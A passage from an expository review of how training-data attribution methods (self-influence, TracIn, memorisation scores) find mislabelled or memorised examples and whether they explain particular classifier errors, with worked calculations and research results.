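Most of these experiments change labels at random, but human errors tend to follow patterns. An annotator who can't tell two breeds apart will confuse them repeatedly, and everything in a badly named folder gets the same wrong label. Dang and colleagues' results suggest that such patterns can make the errors harder to find, depending on whether the mislabelled examples resemble one another.

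Their similarity method uses neither loss nor gradients. For each training example, it uses the features in the network's last layer to find the most similar examples among 1,000 held back from training, and counts how many have the same label. The idea is that a mislabelled snippet about football still resembles other snippets about sport. With 5% of the snippet labels changed, the method's detection accuracy was 85.3% for random changes and 86.7% when each class had one fixed wrong label. When the changed labels belonged to a dense cluster of similar snippets, accuracy was 47.6%.

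The film reviews give a rough idea of how much these figures vary by chance. They have only two classes, so a random change and a fixed wrong label are the same, yet the detection accuracies were 65.0% and 67.8%. The small difference between the first two figures for the snippets is therefore probably due to chance, but the result for the cluster is far outside that range.

A small calculation shows why self-influence also works poorly on clusters. Suppose the training set contains 50 nearly identical photographs of sheep in one barn, and a logistic regression has one parameter that affects only these photographs. Training will make the predicted probability of "dog" match the share of the 50 labelled "dog". Each photograph has a leverage of 1/50, so the predicted rise in its loss after deletion is r/(1 − r) divided by 50.

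| Photographs labelled "dog" | Self-influence of each mislabelled sheep | Self-influence of each correctly labelled sheep |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 50 | 0.18 | 0.002 |
| 25 of 50 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 45 of 50 | 0.002 | 0.18 |

When five of the 50 sheep are mislabelled, those five score 81 times as high as the others. When 45 are mislabelled, the ranking reverses, and a reviewer who trusted it would start with the only five correct labels. If all 50 were labelled "dog", the model would fit them all and none would stand out. A ranking by loss reverses at the same point. This calculation is an extreme case because real photographs share features with the rest of the data. Still, no method that relies on inconsistent labels can find an error if all the relevant examples have the same error.

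This is a serious limitation when explaining a confident error, because a group like this could easily cause one, and self-influence would rank it near the bottom.

### Labels that nobody changed on purpose

Real labelling errors come with no record, so someone has to judge which labels are wrong. Zhu and Cangelosi calculated self-influence for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, with its original labels, and inspected the 20 highest-scoring images. They considered 16 wrongly labelled or ambiguous. Two digits labelled 3 looked more like 8s, two labelled 7 could have been 4s or 9s, and one labelled 2 was barely legible.

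Sixteen out of 20 is a high rate, but it includes both mislabelled and atypical examples, so the precision for wrong labels alone could be anything up to 80%. Looking at an example may not always be enough to tell which kind it is. If a digit could be either a 7 or a 9, only the person who wrote it knows whether the label is wrong. The recall is also unknown, because calculating it would require counting the wrong labels in the whole training set.

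Precision also depends on what share of the labels are wrong. According to Dang and colleagues, human error rates in real datasets range from a few percent to tens of percent. Suppose a ranking always places 80% of the wrong labels in the first fifth of the list. If 10% of all labels are wrong, 40% of the examples in that fifth are mislabelled. If 1% are wrong, only 4% are, and a reviewer would check 25 examples for every error found. Experiments that plant errors in 10% or 20% of the data can therefore greatly overstate how strongly a high score indicates a wrong label in a carefully labelled dataset.

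Developers can sometimes use the scores without deciding which labels are wrong. Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, describe work on medical images in which Braun and colleagues automatically gave less weight to training examples with outlying influence scores. The resulting models were more accurate. This approach tolerates some false alarms because a correctly labelled scan with a high score loses some weight but stays in the training set.

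### From a wrong label to a wrong prediction

A self-influence ranking doesn't use a test input. The sheep filed under "dog" ranks the same whether the developer wants to explain the misclassified sheep on the hillside or a truck misclassified as a car. Success at finding planted errors is therefore weak evidence that a method can explain a particular prediction.

Yang and colleagues used handwritten digits to test how well the scores find wrong labels and how well they explain predictions. For the second test, they trained 5,000 models on random subsets of the data and compared the actual test losses with the losses the scores predicted. The rank correlations ranged from 0.10 for influence functions to 0.16 for Integrated Influence, where 1 is perfect agreement. All the methods found planted label errors quite well, with AUCs of at least 0.85, but predicted the losses poorly. TracIn predicted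 the losses better than influence functions did, with a correlation of 0.14, but was slightly worse at finding wrong labels.

Li and colleagues' results show a similar mismatch between networks. With learned weights, TracIn found planted errors much better in the ViT-B/16 (AUC 0.836) than in the ResNet-18 (0.615). But it predicted how the output would change with the training data better in the ResNet-18 (rank correlation 0.24) than in the ViT-B/16 (0.18).

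Even when a label is certainly wrong, its effect on a prediction depends on whether the developer removes the example or corrects the label. Brophy and colleagues point out that the examples that change a prediction most when removed may not be the ones that change it most when relabelled. Removing the sheep labelled "dog" takes away one piece of evidence for "dog", while correcting its label also adds one for "sheep".

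Garima and colleagues' network misclassified 6.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images when it trained on the original labels and 13.0% after they changed a tenth of those labels. The planted errors reduced accuracy, and correcting those that TracIn ranked highly recovered some of the loss. But the network also made many mistakes without the planted errors, and a developer can't tell from a list of mislabelled training images which of the 13.0% it would have misclassified anyway.

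## When do wrong labels or unusual examples really cause a test error?

To find out which errors come from the training data, researchers can add a known fault to the data, retrain the model and look for errors that appear only after the change.

Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the 24 child patients from the training data of their hospital readmission model, which then misjudged children in the test set. The deletion clearly caused those errors. The four remaining children dominated the influence scores for one of the errors, but that does not show that removing them would correct it.

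Koh and Liang did not retrain the model without these children, but a simplified calculation suggests what would happen. Half of the patients in the training set were readmitted to hospital, so suppose that the model predicts a 50% chance of readmission when no feature raises or lowers it. Suppose also that the test child differs from such a patient only in the "child" feature. Logistic regression without a penalty on large coefficients would then predict a probability for the test child equal to the readmission rate among the training children.

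| Children in the training set | Readmission rate | Prediction for the test child |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 3 of 24 | 12.5% |
| The four that Koh and Liang kept | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| After removing one readmitted child | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| After removing two | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| After removing all three | 0 of 1 | close to 0% |
| After removing all four | none left | 50% |

If the test child did not return to hospital, a prediction of 75% is an error, and removing any one of the readmitted children from the training data does not correct it. Removing all three does, but the model's predictions for children then rest on a single patient. All four records were accurate, which shows that removing records can correct an error even when nothing is wrong with them. The sensible repair here is to put the missing children back.

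### How many wrong labels does an error need?

Wrong labels can also cause an error as a group, like the forty sheep in the "dog" folder. We can see how many it takes in a classifier that predicts by weighted vote. Each training photograph counts as a vote for its own label, weighted by how closely it resembles the new photograph, and the predicted probability of a class is its share of the weighted vote. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, cite work showing that random forests, which combine many decision trees, are equivalent to such a vote. The weighted vote only roughly describes deep networks.

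Suppose four correctly labelled sheep resemble the hillside sheep and each has a weight of 1. The table lists different sets of sheep mislabelled "dog" that we add to these four.

| Sheep labelled "dog" | Votes for "dog" | Votes for "sheep" | Probability of "dog" | After removing one mislabelled photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary sheep | 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 96 ordinary sheep | 96 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
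| One near-duplicate of the test photograph | 96 | 4 | 0.96 | 0 |
| The same near-duplicate, plus a correctly labelled one | 96 | 100 | 0.49 | 0 |

The single ordinary sheep doesn't cause an error because other training examples outweigh it. The near-duplicate alone causes an error as confident as the one the 96 ordinary sheep cause together. To correct the error caused by the 96 sheep, a developer would have to remove 93 of them or relabel 47.

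Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, search for groups directly. They start with a few items with verified labels and look for the smallest set of label changes that would make the retrained model classify those items correctly. Experts then check the labels in that set. In the example with 96 sheep, correcting any 47 of the labels would fix the prediction, so the smallest repair would leave 49 wrong labels in the data. The repair might also change correct labels, since changing enough labels can alter almost any prediction, so the experts' check is essential.

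### Scattered and concentrated errors

The effect of wrong labels depends on how common they are among similar examples. Suppose that 1,500 of 50,000 images in ten equal classes have wrong labels. If the errors are scattered evenly, 3% of the images in each class are mislabelled, with their labels divided among nine wrong classes. If all 1,500 are cats with the same wrong label, they make up 30% of the cats. If these mislabelled cats include nine tenths of the black cats, even a classifier that predicts the most common label among similar examples will get black cats wrong, while its predictions for other animals may hardly change.

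Nakkiran and Bansal gave the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 only two labels, "animal" and "object", and changed the label of 30% of the cats (1,500 images) to "object". They then trained a network until it fitted every training label. Although the labels did not distinguish cats from other animals, the network classified roughly 30% of the cats in the test set as objects, while other animals were largely unaffected.

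This result also shows a limit of the voting picture, because an ideal classifier would follow the majority and call every cat an animal. In a related experiment on the original ten classes, Nakkiran and Bansal varied the share of one class that had a particular wrong label. The share of test images that received the wrong label rose roughly in step with it, instead of jumping at one half. A network that fits all its training labels can therefore repeat wrong labels on test images even when most labels in the class are correct. But if its error rate in each class follows the share of wrong labels there, scattering the same 1,500 wrong labels across all classes would put about 3% of test cats at risk of error instead of 30%.

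Concentrated label errors shift a model's test predictions for a group of inputs only if the model has learned the wrong labels and can distinguish that group from others. When Nakkiran and Bansal stopped training early, before the network had learned the wrong labels, the effect disappeared. It also disappeared in a simpler, fully connected network, which can't tell cats from dogs well enough to treat them differently. The groups a model can distinguish may not match the ones a person would pick out.

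Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, went on to remove the suspected causes. They swapped some labels between similar classes, such as 1 and 7 in handwritten digits or cat and dog in CIFAR-10, and the resulting test errors were concentrated in those classes. Using half of the errors, they ranked the training examples by how much each conflicts with the correct answers. The ranking works by adjusting the trained model to get those test inputs right, while a penalty keeps its parameters close to their old values. The score of a training example z is

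r(z) = log p(z | θ) − log p(z | θ₊)

where p(z | θ) is the probability of the example's recorded label under the original parameters θ, and θ₊ is the adjusted parameters. A high score means that correcting the test errors makes the model less willing to predict the recorded label of z. Tanno and colleagues show that the influence function is a special case in which the adjustment consists of a single step.

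They then removed the highest-ranked examples, continued training on the rest and measured accuracy on the other half of the errors, which they hadn't used for the ranking. Removing examples by their ranking or by several versions of influence scores corrected more of these errors than removing examples at random. This comparison matters because almost any change to a model will correct some of its earlier errors. Doing better than random removal on the unused half suggests that the errors had common causes. But these are accuracies over a set of errors, so they don't show that a particular training example caused a particular error.

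On a training set of 3,000 digits, removing about 1,000 top-ranked examples corrected more errors than removing every deliberately mislabelled example, so some correctly labelled digits must also have contributed to the errors.

An improvement in overall accuracy is even weaker evidence that the removed examples caused a particular error. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* reports that removing the examples its method flagged raised test accuracy in all 11 settings. Removing the same number of high-loss examples also raised accuracy in all 11, though by less in ten of them. These results show that the flagged examples were harmful in general, but any given error may have survived their removal.

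### Ten false labels out of ten, and three out of ten

Jørgensen and colleagues also introduced concentrated label errors, relabelling a fifth of their 5,949 training 9s as 4s and leaving the 5,842 real 4s unchanged. For one misclassified 9, the ten most harmful training images were all mislabelled, and the ten most helpful were all correctly labelled 9s.

The scores were clearly picking out the mislabelled digits, because chance would almost never produce this result. About 1,190 images, or 10% of the training set, had false labels. But images that make the model more likely to answer "4" will mostly be labelled 4, so the relevant rate is the 17% of images with that label that were really 9s (1,190 of 7,032). Ten images drawn at random from those 7,032 would all be mislabelled about once in 50 million tries.

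The list is much weaker evidence about the cause of this error. A 9 labelled 4 resembles the test image and tends to have a large residual, so it would score highly for almost any 9 that the model classifies as a 4. Removing the ten listed images would leave about 1,180 others with the same fault. Jørgensen and colleagues did not retrain without the ten, but they did train a second model on the original labels. It had a lower validation loss and higher accuracy, so the false labels as a group did cause errors. They don't report whether that model classified this 9 correctly.

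The researchers also tried several networks on the digits and chose the one most clearly affected by the false labels. This makes sense for testing a detection method, but the same labels may do less damage in a network that a developer chose for its accuracy.

The chest X-ray result, three false labels out of ten for one misclassified scan, should be interpreted more cautiously. The task was to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and Jørgensen and colleagues changed 20% of the positive labels to negative. They consider three out of ten more than chance would produce because "only 20% of training samples are flipped", but the 20% refers to the positive scans, not to all the training samples.

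If the model missed an effusion in this scan, the right comparison is again with the images labelled "negative", the label it wrongly predicted. How many of those labels are false depends on how many scans were negative to begin with. The labels come from a program that reads radiologists' reports and leaves the label blank if a report doesn't mention the condition. *CheXpert* (2019), the paper by Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues that introduced the dataset, includes blanks in its counts of negatives. *CheXbert* (2020), a paper on labelling such reports, counts blanks separately.

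| How the negatives are counted | Negative before the change | Positives relabelled negative | Share of negative labels that are false | Expected in a list of ten | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanks left out (*CheXbert*) | 25,097 | 15,406 | 38% | 3.8 | 80% |
| Equal numbers of positives and negatives | – | – | 17% | 1.7 | 22% |
| Blanks counted as negative (Irvin and colleagues) | 102,526 | 15,139 | 13% | 1.3 | 13% |

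Jørgensen and colleagues left out missing labels, which suggests a baseline of 38%, so three out of ten would be slightly fewer than expected. But they also kept only one scan per patient and describe the two classes as relatively balanced, so the true baseline may be closer to 17%. Three out of ten is not strong evidence at either baseline, or at the 20% they assume, where three or more would turn up by chance about a third of the time.

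Averaged over all misclassified scans, the images with false labels had higher harmful scores, though with much more overlap than for the digits. The false labels may therefore have contributed to the model's errors in general, but the list for this scan gives little reason to think they caused this error. As with the digits, nobody removed the listed images to see whether the prediction changed.

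### Correctly labelled examples

An unusual training example may do no harm. Tanno and colleagues added random visual noise to 30% of the training images in four classes, or about 12% of the training set. Removing all the noisy images and retraining corrected few of the test errors. Removing the examples at the top of their ranking corrected more. Few of these were noisy images; they included badly written digits, close-up views of vehicles and a labelling error that was already in the data.

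A likely reason is that clean test images don't share the noise. As in the logistic regression example, an unusual feature affects a prediction only if the test input has it too. Tanno and colleagues also used images with small, deliberate changes that had fooled another network, and labelled each one with that network's wrong answer. Removing these images corrected many more errors than removing the randomly noisy ones. Unlike random noise, the deliberate changes taught the model a consistent link between certain patterns and a wrong class.

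Koh and Liang's attack on their dog and fish classifier shows that one correctly labelled training image can cause a test error. For each of 591 test images that the model classified correctly, they looked for imperceptible changes to the training images that would reverse the prediction after retraining. Changing one training image reversed the prediction for 335 test images (57%). Changing two reversed it for 77%, and changing ten reversed it for all but one.

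The altered training images did cause these errors, since each error appeared only after the change and retraining, but the setting favoured the attack. There were only 1,800 training images, and the attack retrained only the top layer and tailored each change to one test image. Koh and Liang expect such attacks to be harder with more training data. The altered images looked normal to people, but in the network's features the change was about as large as the average distance between an image and the centre of its class.

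Bacha and George added a red square to the corner of the correctly labelled sheep images in a training set, then trained a network to tell sheep from cows. The network learned to use the square as a shortcut and often classified sheep without it as cows. For one such error, the most influential training image was a sheep with the red square. Its label was correct and it was typical of the sheep in the training set, so a search for mislabelled or atypical examples would have missed the problem.

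In a second experiment, they put a coloured square on between 0% and 100% of the dogs in a three-class version of CIFAR-10 and trained a new network at each of 17 levels. The more dogs had the square, the more often the networks mistook ships with the same square for dogs. The networks could still recognise dogs without the square until nearly all the training dogs had it. The share of marked dogs was the only thing they deliberately changed, so this is good evidence that the marked dogs as a group caused the errors, though it doesn't show that any one of them was necessary.

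### The sheep and the dalmatian

Bacha and George examined a misclassified picture of a sheep without having planted a cause for the error. Their method traced the error to two training pictures, one of a dalmatian and one of a dog and a sheep together. The method also maps the pixels that contribute most to a picture's score, and in both training pictures the map highlighted the dog.

Their score is the cosine of the angle between the training and test gradients, so gradient size doesn't affect it. A strongly negative score means that if the finished network took one more small training step on the dalmatian, its loss on "sheep" for the test photograph would be expected to rise. The score doesn't show what would have happened if the network had never seen the dalmatian. Other dogs in the training set might well have taught it the same thing. Bacha and George also start from a network already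 trained on ImageNet, which includes more than a hundred kinds of dog. If the confusion began there, no image from the later training set would be its original source.

Their quantitative test compares top-ranked pixels with random pixels, not top-ranked training examples with random ones, so it does not settle the question. They trained a network on 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images and held out the rest. For each of 50 test images, they chose the 20 most helpful held-out images, which made 1,000 pairs. They kept a share of the pixels in each helpful image, replaced the rest with an average colour, trained the network for one step on the result and measured the change in loss on the test image.

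When Bacha and George kept the top-ranked 10% of pixels, the test loss fell by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 for a random 10%. The top-ranked pixels did significantly better than random ones at shares up to 60%, and the difference was no longer clear at 70%. So the maps do find the more useful parts of a helpful image. However, the test included no harmful images and no images from the network's own training. The dalmatian is a plausible explanation for the error, but they did not test whether removing it would have changed the prediction.

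### Mislabelled near-duplicates

A single training example is most convincingly to blame for a test error when it is a mislabelled near-duplicate of the test input. Suppose the photographer took two almost identical pictures of the hillside sheep, and one is in the training set with the label "dog" while the other is the test input. A network that has learned this label will probably also label the test picture "dog", because it can hardly distinguish the two pictures. Without the mislabelled picture, the network would probably classify the test picture correctly, because of the other sheep in the training set.

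Nakkiran and Bansal's work offers some support for this view. They prove that their account of how errors carry over to the test set holds for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example. They take this as a sign that deep networks also rely on nearby examples, but their proof doesn't cover deep networks.

If 30% of the cats in a nearest-neighbour classifier's training set are mislabelled at random, about 30% of test cats have a mislabelled nearest neighbour. When that neighbour is removed, the classifier uses the next nearest one, which is correctly labelled about 70% of the time, so a single removal corrects about 70% of the errors. If the wrong labels occur in clusters, the next neighbour is probably mislabelled too, and a single removal corrects far fewer.

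Removing a mislabelled example helps only if other training data support the right answer. Bacha and George analyse a linear model with two inputs in which only one training example has information about the second input. This example determines the entire prediction for a test input that depends only on the second input. If both the example and the test input have the value 1, the correct output is 1, and the penalty on large parameters is 0.1, the model predicts 0.91. If the example's recorded output is −1 instead, the prediction is −0.91. Removing the example changes the prediction to 0, which is still not the right answer, so the recorded output must be corrected to restore 0.91.

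A near-duplicate may also be missing from the top of an influence list, because the residual is small once the network has fully learned the wrong label. With a residual of 0.002, a similarity of 1 gives a product of only 0.002, about a fiftieth of what the mislabelled lamb scored before the network learned its label. The inverse Hessian may make up some of the difference, but searching the training set directly for images that resemble the test input is safer. If the search finds a near-duplicate with the wrongly predicted label, the developer should check both labels, since the error may be in the test set.

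## What part does memorisation play?

A mislabelled near-duplicate can cause a test error only if the network learns its wrong label. When nothing else in the training set supports that label, the network has to memorise it. Networks also memorise correctly labelled pictures that resemble few others, and this often makes them more accurate on new inputs.

### Labels that depend on a single example

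Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined the memorisation of training example i as

mem(i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ] − Pr[h₋ᵢ(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the example's input and recorded label, h is a model trained on the full training set, and h₋ᵢ is a model trained without the example. The probabilities cover the random variation between training runs. Suppose that 98 of 100 networks classify the mislabelled lamb as a dog when it is in the training set, and 3 of 100 do so when it isn't. Its memorisation is 0.95. For an ordinary dog, the figures might be 100 and 97, which gives 0.03. The networks fit both labels, but only the lamb's label depends on the example itself.

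Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, use the same comparison to measure the influence of a training example on a test input t:

infl(i, t) = Pr[h(x_t) = y_t] − Pr[h₋ᵢ(x_t) = y_t]

The value is positive for helpful examples and negative for harmful ones. If t is training example i itself, this formula becomes the first one, so memorisation is an example's influence on itself. The self-influence scores in the label-cleaning experiments use gradients and measure changes in the loss, whereas memorisation is defined by retraining and measures how often the model gives the recorded label. A mislabelled example that the model has fitted can therefore have high memorisation even though its gradient has almost vanished.

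Feldman also shows that the average memorisation over a training set should equal the gap between training and test accuracy. If a network fits every training label but classifies 76% of test images correctly, the average is about 0.24.

A mislabelled example can have a low memorisation value. Each of the forty sheep in the "dog" folder would have a value close to zero, because the model would learn the same mistake from the other thirty-nine.

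### Why accurate learning can require memorisation

Feldman argues that the best possible accuracy can require memorising labels, even though doing so looks like a failure to learn anything general. Each class is a mixture of many kinds of input, such as dalmatians seen from the side or poodles in coats. A few kinds are common and many are rare, a pattern called a long tail. The argument assumes that a learner can't reliably classify some kinds until it has seen at least one example of each.

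In a large training set, many kinds of example appear exactly once. Some of these kinds will appear again in the test data, so learning the label of the one example helps. Others are so rare that they will almost never recur. The learner can't tell from a single example whether its kind will recur.

Feldman gives an extreme case, applied here to 10,000 training photographs. Half of all photographs come from 5,000 kinds, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000, and the other half come from 50 million kinds, each with a frequency of 1 in 100 million. The training set will contain about 1,800 photographs from the first group that are the only ones of their kind, and about 5,000 from the second. Memorising the 1,800 lets the model classify 18% of future photographs correctly, while memorising the 5,000 helps with only about one in 20,000. Since the model can't tell the two groups apart, it has to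 memorise all 6,800 to guarantee the 18%.

A more realistic case is the Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, and each of their kinds makes up on average about 0.47/50,000 of future inputs. With ten equally common classes, a learner that only guesses the labels of these examples gets nine tenths of them wrong. This raises its test error about 7 percentage points (0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9) above the best achievable error of about 15%.

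The argument also holds when some labels are wrong. If an example is the only one of its kind and its recorded label is more likely to be right than any other, memorising that label is still the best choice, even though the learner will memorise some wrong labels this way. The benefit is proportional to the margin between the probability that the recorded label is right and the probability of the next most likely label. With two classes and labels that are right 90% of the time, the margin is 0.8, so the benefit is four fifths of what it would be if every label were right.

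This does not justify memorising an ordinary sheep mislabelled "dog". When the training set has many similar sheep with correct labels, a learner can work out the right label from them, and Feldman notes that memorising the wrong one is unnecessary and can be harmful. He suggests that networks do it anyway because standard datasets contain few wrong labels, mostly on atypical examples, so developers have tuned their training methods to memorise aggressively.

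In an apparent counterexample, Arpit and colleagues found that some ways of restraining a network reduce its ability to fit random labels without much loss of accuracy on real ones. Feldman replies that nearly all of these networks still fitted their real training labels almost perfectly, so they could still memorise where necessary.

Feldman's evidence in 2019 was also indirect. Differentially private training strictly limits how much any single example can change the model. In results he cites, it lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. Private training also adds random noise, which may account for part of the drop.

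### Thousands of models on random subsets

Testing the theory directly means measuring memorisation. Retraining without each of 50,000 examples in turn, often enough to average out the random variation, would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang reduced this to a few thousand by leaving out many examples at once:

1. Draw a random 70% of the training set and train a network on it.
2. Repeat this with a new random subset each time, 4,000 times for handwritten digits (MNIST) and CIFAR-100, and 2,000 times for ImageNet.
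3. For each training example, find the share of networks trained with it that predict its label, and subtract the same share for networks trained without it. The result estimates the example's memorisation.
4. Make the same comparison for each pair of a training example and a test image, using the share of networks that classify the test image correctly. The result estimates influence.

With 4,000 networks, about 2,800 were trained on a given example and 1,200 were not, so the standard error of an estimate is at most about 0.017. Fewer networks are needed because each one provides evidence about every example.

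The subsets also change what the method measures. Suppose two copies of a picture have the same wrong label, and either one is enough for the model to learn that label. Removing one copy from the full training set changes nothing, so the original definition gives zero. In the random subsets, the other copy is absent 30% of the time, so the estimate is about 0.3. With forty copies, the estimate is practically zero again.

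Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, trained 1,000 networks on random subsets of 20,000 CIFAR-10 images and found a pair of near-duplicates. By their loss-based measure, one image had an influence of 0.6680 on itself, and the other had an influence of 0.6681 on it. A developer who looked only at the first image's influence on itself would miss the near-duplicate's similar influence.

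Feldman and Zhang found a great deal of memorisation in ImageNet, where about 32% of training images had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for the same number of random images. As the theory predicts, images with values near 1 were atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled.

A high memorisation score is no better than a high influence score at showing that a label is wrong. *Captured by Captions* (2025) used a related score for models that match pictures with text. The score averaged 0.586 for pictures with deliberately wrong captions, but it was also substantial for the others, averaging 0.440.

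The theory also predicts that single memorised examples improve the classification of particular test images. To find such cases, Feldman and Zhang selected pairs of training and test images with the same label, in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

| Dataset | Pairs | Test images in these pairs | Share of the test set | Test images with only one such training image |
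|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Most of the test images in these pairs depend strongly on a single training image. Two separate sets of 2,000 networks trained on CIFAR-100 gave 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of the pairs in each set also appeared in the other, so the selection is fairly stable. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) presents a method that needs much less computation and no retraining, and it picked out the same training images in the examples the paper compared.

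Feldman and Zhang then removed all the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 2% of the training set, and trained 100 new networks. Average test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 affected test images, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. These images account for about 238 of the roughly 254 additional errors in the whole test set of 10,000. This concentration of errors where the influence estimates had predicted them is strong evidence that the estimates pick out real effects.

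Part of the benefit of memorisation comes from how people collected the data. Pairs of training and test images with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken together, and memorising such pictures would help less if the test images came from elsewhere. But more than 80% of the pairs had lower values, and most of those were similar pictures from different sources.

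### When the memorised label is wrong

These experiments count only helpful pairs. If a training image of a sheep mislabelled as a dog makes networks classify a similar test sheep as a dog, the pair is excluded because the labels differ and the influence is negative. This choice suits Feldman and Zhang's theory, which concerns improvements on examples of the same kind, but their counts can't show how often a memorised wrong label causes an error.

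One could answer that question with the same networks, because step 4 also produces negative values. Suppose 20% of the networks trained with the mislabelled sheep classify the hillside sheep correctly, compared with 80% of those trained without it. The influence is then −0.6. To find harmful pairs, one would select those with large negative values and then check the labels of the training images by hand.

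Meeus and colleagues came close to such a search. They calculated the influence of 1,500 short texts on one another in a language model and found that some worsened the model's predictions for others. But they didn't study wrong labels or count the harmful pairs.

There are good reasons to expect memorising wrong labels to do some harm. The long-tail argument itself assumes that learning one example changes the predictions for others of the same kind, and a wrong label could affect those predictions just as a right one does. *Influential Rank* (2021) illustrates this with a classifier that bends its decision boundary to fit a mislabelled point. The bend puts a correctly labelled point nearby on the wrong side, but helps the classifier with some other points. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, also reports that memorising wrong labels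 makes networks easier to fool with small, deliberate changes to an input.

How far the harm reaches is easier to work out for a weighted vote. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) analyses one that fits every training label. If the weights fall quickly enough with distance, wrong labels affect only the predictions close to them. When a share p of the labels is wrong at random and only the k nearest examples matter, the probability of an error caused by wrong labels is at most

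1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For p = 0.03 and k = 5, the bound is 14%. The true figure may be much lower, because the bound treats a single wrong label among the five as enough to cause an error.

In deep networks, it is less predictable which test images a memorised label will affect. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and trained 20 networks that differed only in their starting parameters. The networks eventually agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On test images, they grew increasingly confident during training but disagreed, and each label was equally likely across starting parameters. If every network had copied the label of the most similar training image, by some fixed measure of similarity, they would have agreed on the test images too.

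The developer has to explain a confident error made by one particular network. If a memorised wrong label spreads to different test images in each training run, it can cause an error in one network and not in the next. An average over thousands of networks would mostly not show this. A mislabelled image that reverses the prediction for a particular test image in one run out of ten has an influence of only −0.1, too small to pass a threshold of 0.15 in either direction.

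Completely random labels are an extreme case because there are no correct labels to constrain the predictions. In ordinary data, correctly labelled training images similar to a test image should make its predictions vary much less. *Reason to Rote* (2025), a study of language models on reasoning tasks, cites extensive evidence that memorising scattered wrong labels does little harm to performance on clean new inputs. One model it examined fitted the wrong labels through only slight changes to its existing internal patterns.

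Scattered wrong labels may therefore do little harm to overall accuracy but still cause a few individual errors, most plausibly on near-duplicates. None of these studies measures how many errors arise this way.

### Memorisation before the last layer

Training thousands of full networks takes a lot of computation, so Feldman and Zhang tried a shortcut. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100 and saved the features it computed for each image just before the last layer. Then they repeated their procedure with 4,000 random subsets, but trained only a new last layer on the saved features each time, which was 720 times faster.

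When only the last layer was trained, just 38 training images had a memorisation of at least 0.25, compared with 18,099 when the whole network was trained each time. The last layer had more than 200,000 parameters, so it probably had the capacity to memorise.

The saved features explain this. The original network was trained on all the images, including those left out when training a new last layer, and had already learned to give memorised images features similar to those of other images with the same label. If the network gives the mislabelled lamb the features of a dog, a new last layer trained without the lamb will still classify it as a dog.

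The last-layer shortcut still produced 457 training-test pairs with an influence of at least 0.15, but the images in most pairs did not look alike. Last-layer estimates can therefore miss real causes and identify training examples with no visible connection to the test image.

This is a serious problem for representer points, which score examples only through the last layer, and for influence functions when a developer applies them only to that layer to save time. Last-layer methods treat the features as fixed, so they can't account for how an example changed the features during training. For the hillside sheep, they might list ordinary dogs and miss the mislabelled sheep that taught the network to give such pictures the features of a dog. The problem doesn't arise if the developer trained only the last layer, as Koh and Liang did with their dog and fish classifier.

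A newer result also supports this. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* looks for wrong labels by comparing the pattern of each example's gradient, ignoring the gradient's size, with the average pattern for each class. With gradients from only the last layer, the AUC was 0.957 early in training but 0.654 once the network had fitted the wrong labels. With gradients from the four blocks of layers just before it, the AUC was still 0.958 at the end of training. The features of mislabelled images had also moved away from their true class. Apart from the class on the label, the class closest to such an image was its true class at most 8% of the time.

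Dang and colleagues report the opposite for the features just before the output, where mislabelled examples often remained more similar to their true class than to other classes. They attribute this to low noise rates of around 5–10%, but the other study included datasets with similar rates. The networks may have differed in how thoroughly they had fitted the wrong labels. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) also cites earlier evidence that memorisation happens in the last layers, so where it happens may depend on the network and the task.

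### What deleting unusual examples can cost

A developer who deletes every training example with a high self-influence or memorisation score removes rare but correct examples along with the mislabelled ones. The 238 additional errors on CIFAR-100 show how much this can harm accuracy. In the imagined animal collection, deleting the poodle in the woollen coat to fix one confident error might lead the classifier to confidently mistake the next poodle in a coat for a sheep.

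Deleting memorised examples mainly reduces accuracy on groups with few examples. Feldman and Zhang warn that any technique that limits memorisation, as deletion directly does, will disproportionately affect under-represented groups. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of their features. If so, deleting them also reduces accuracy on cases that don't closely resemble them.

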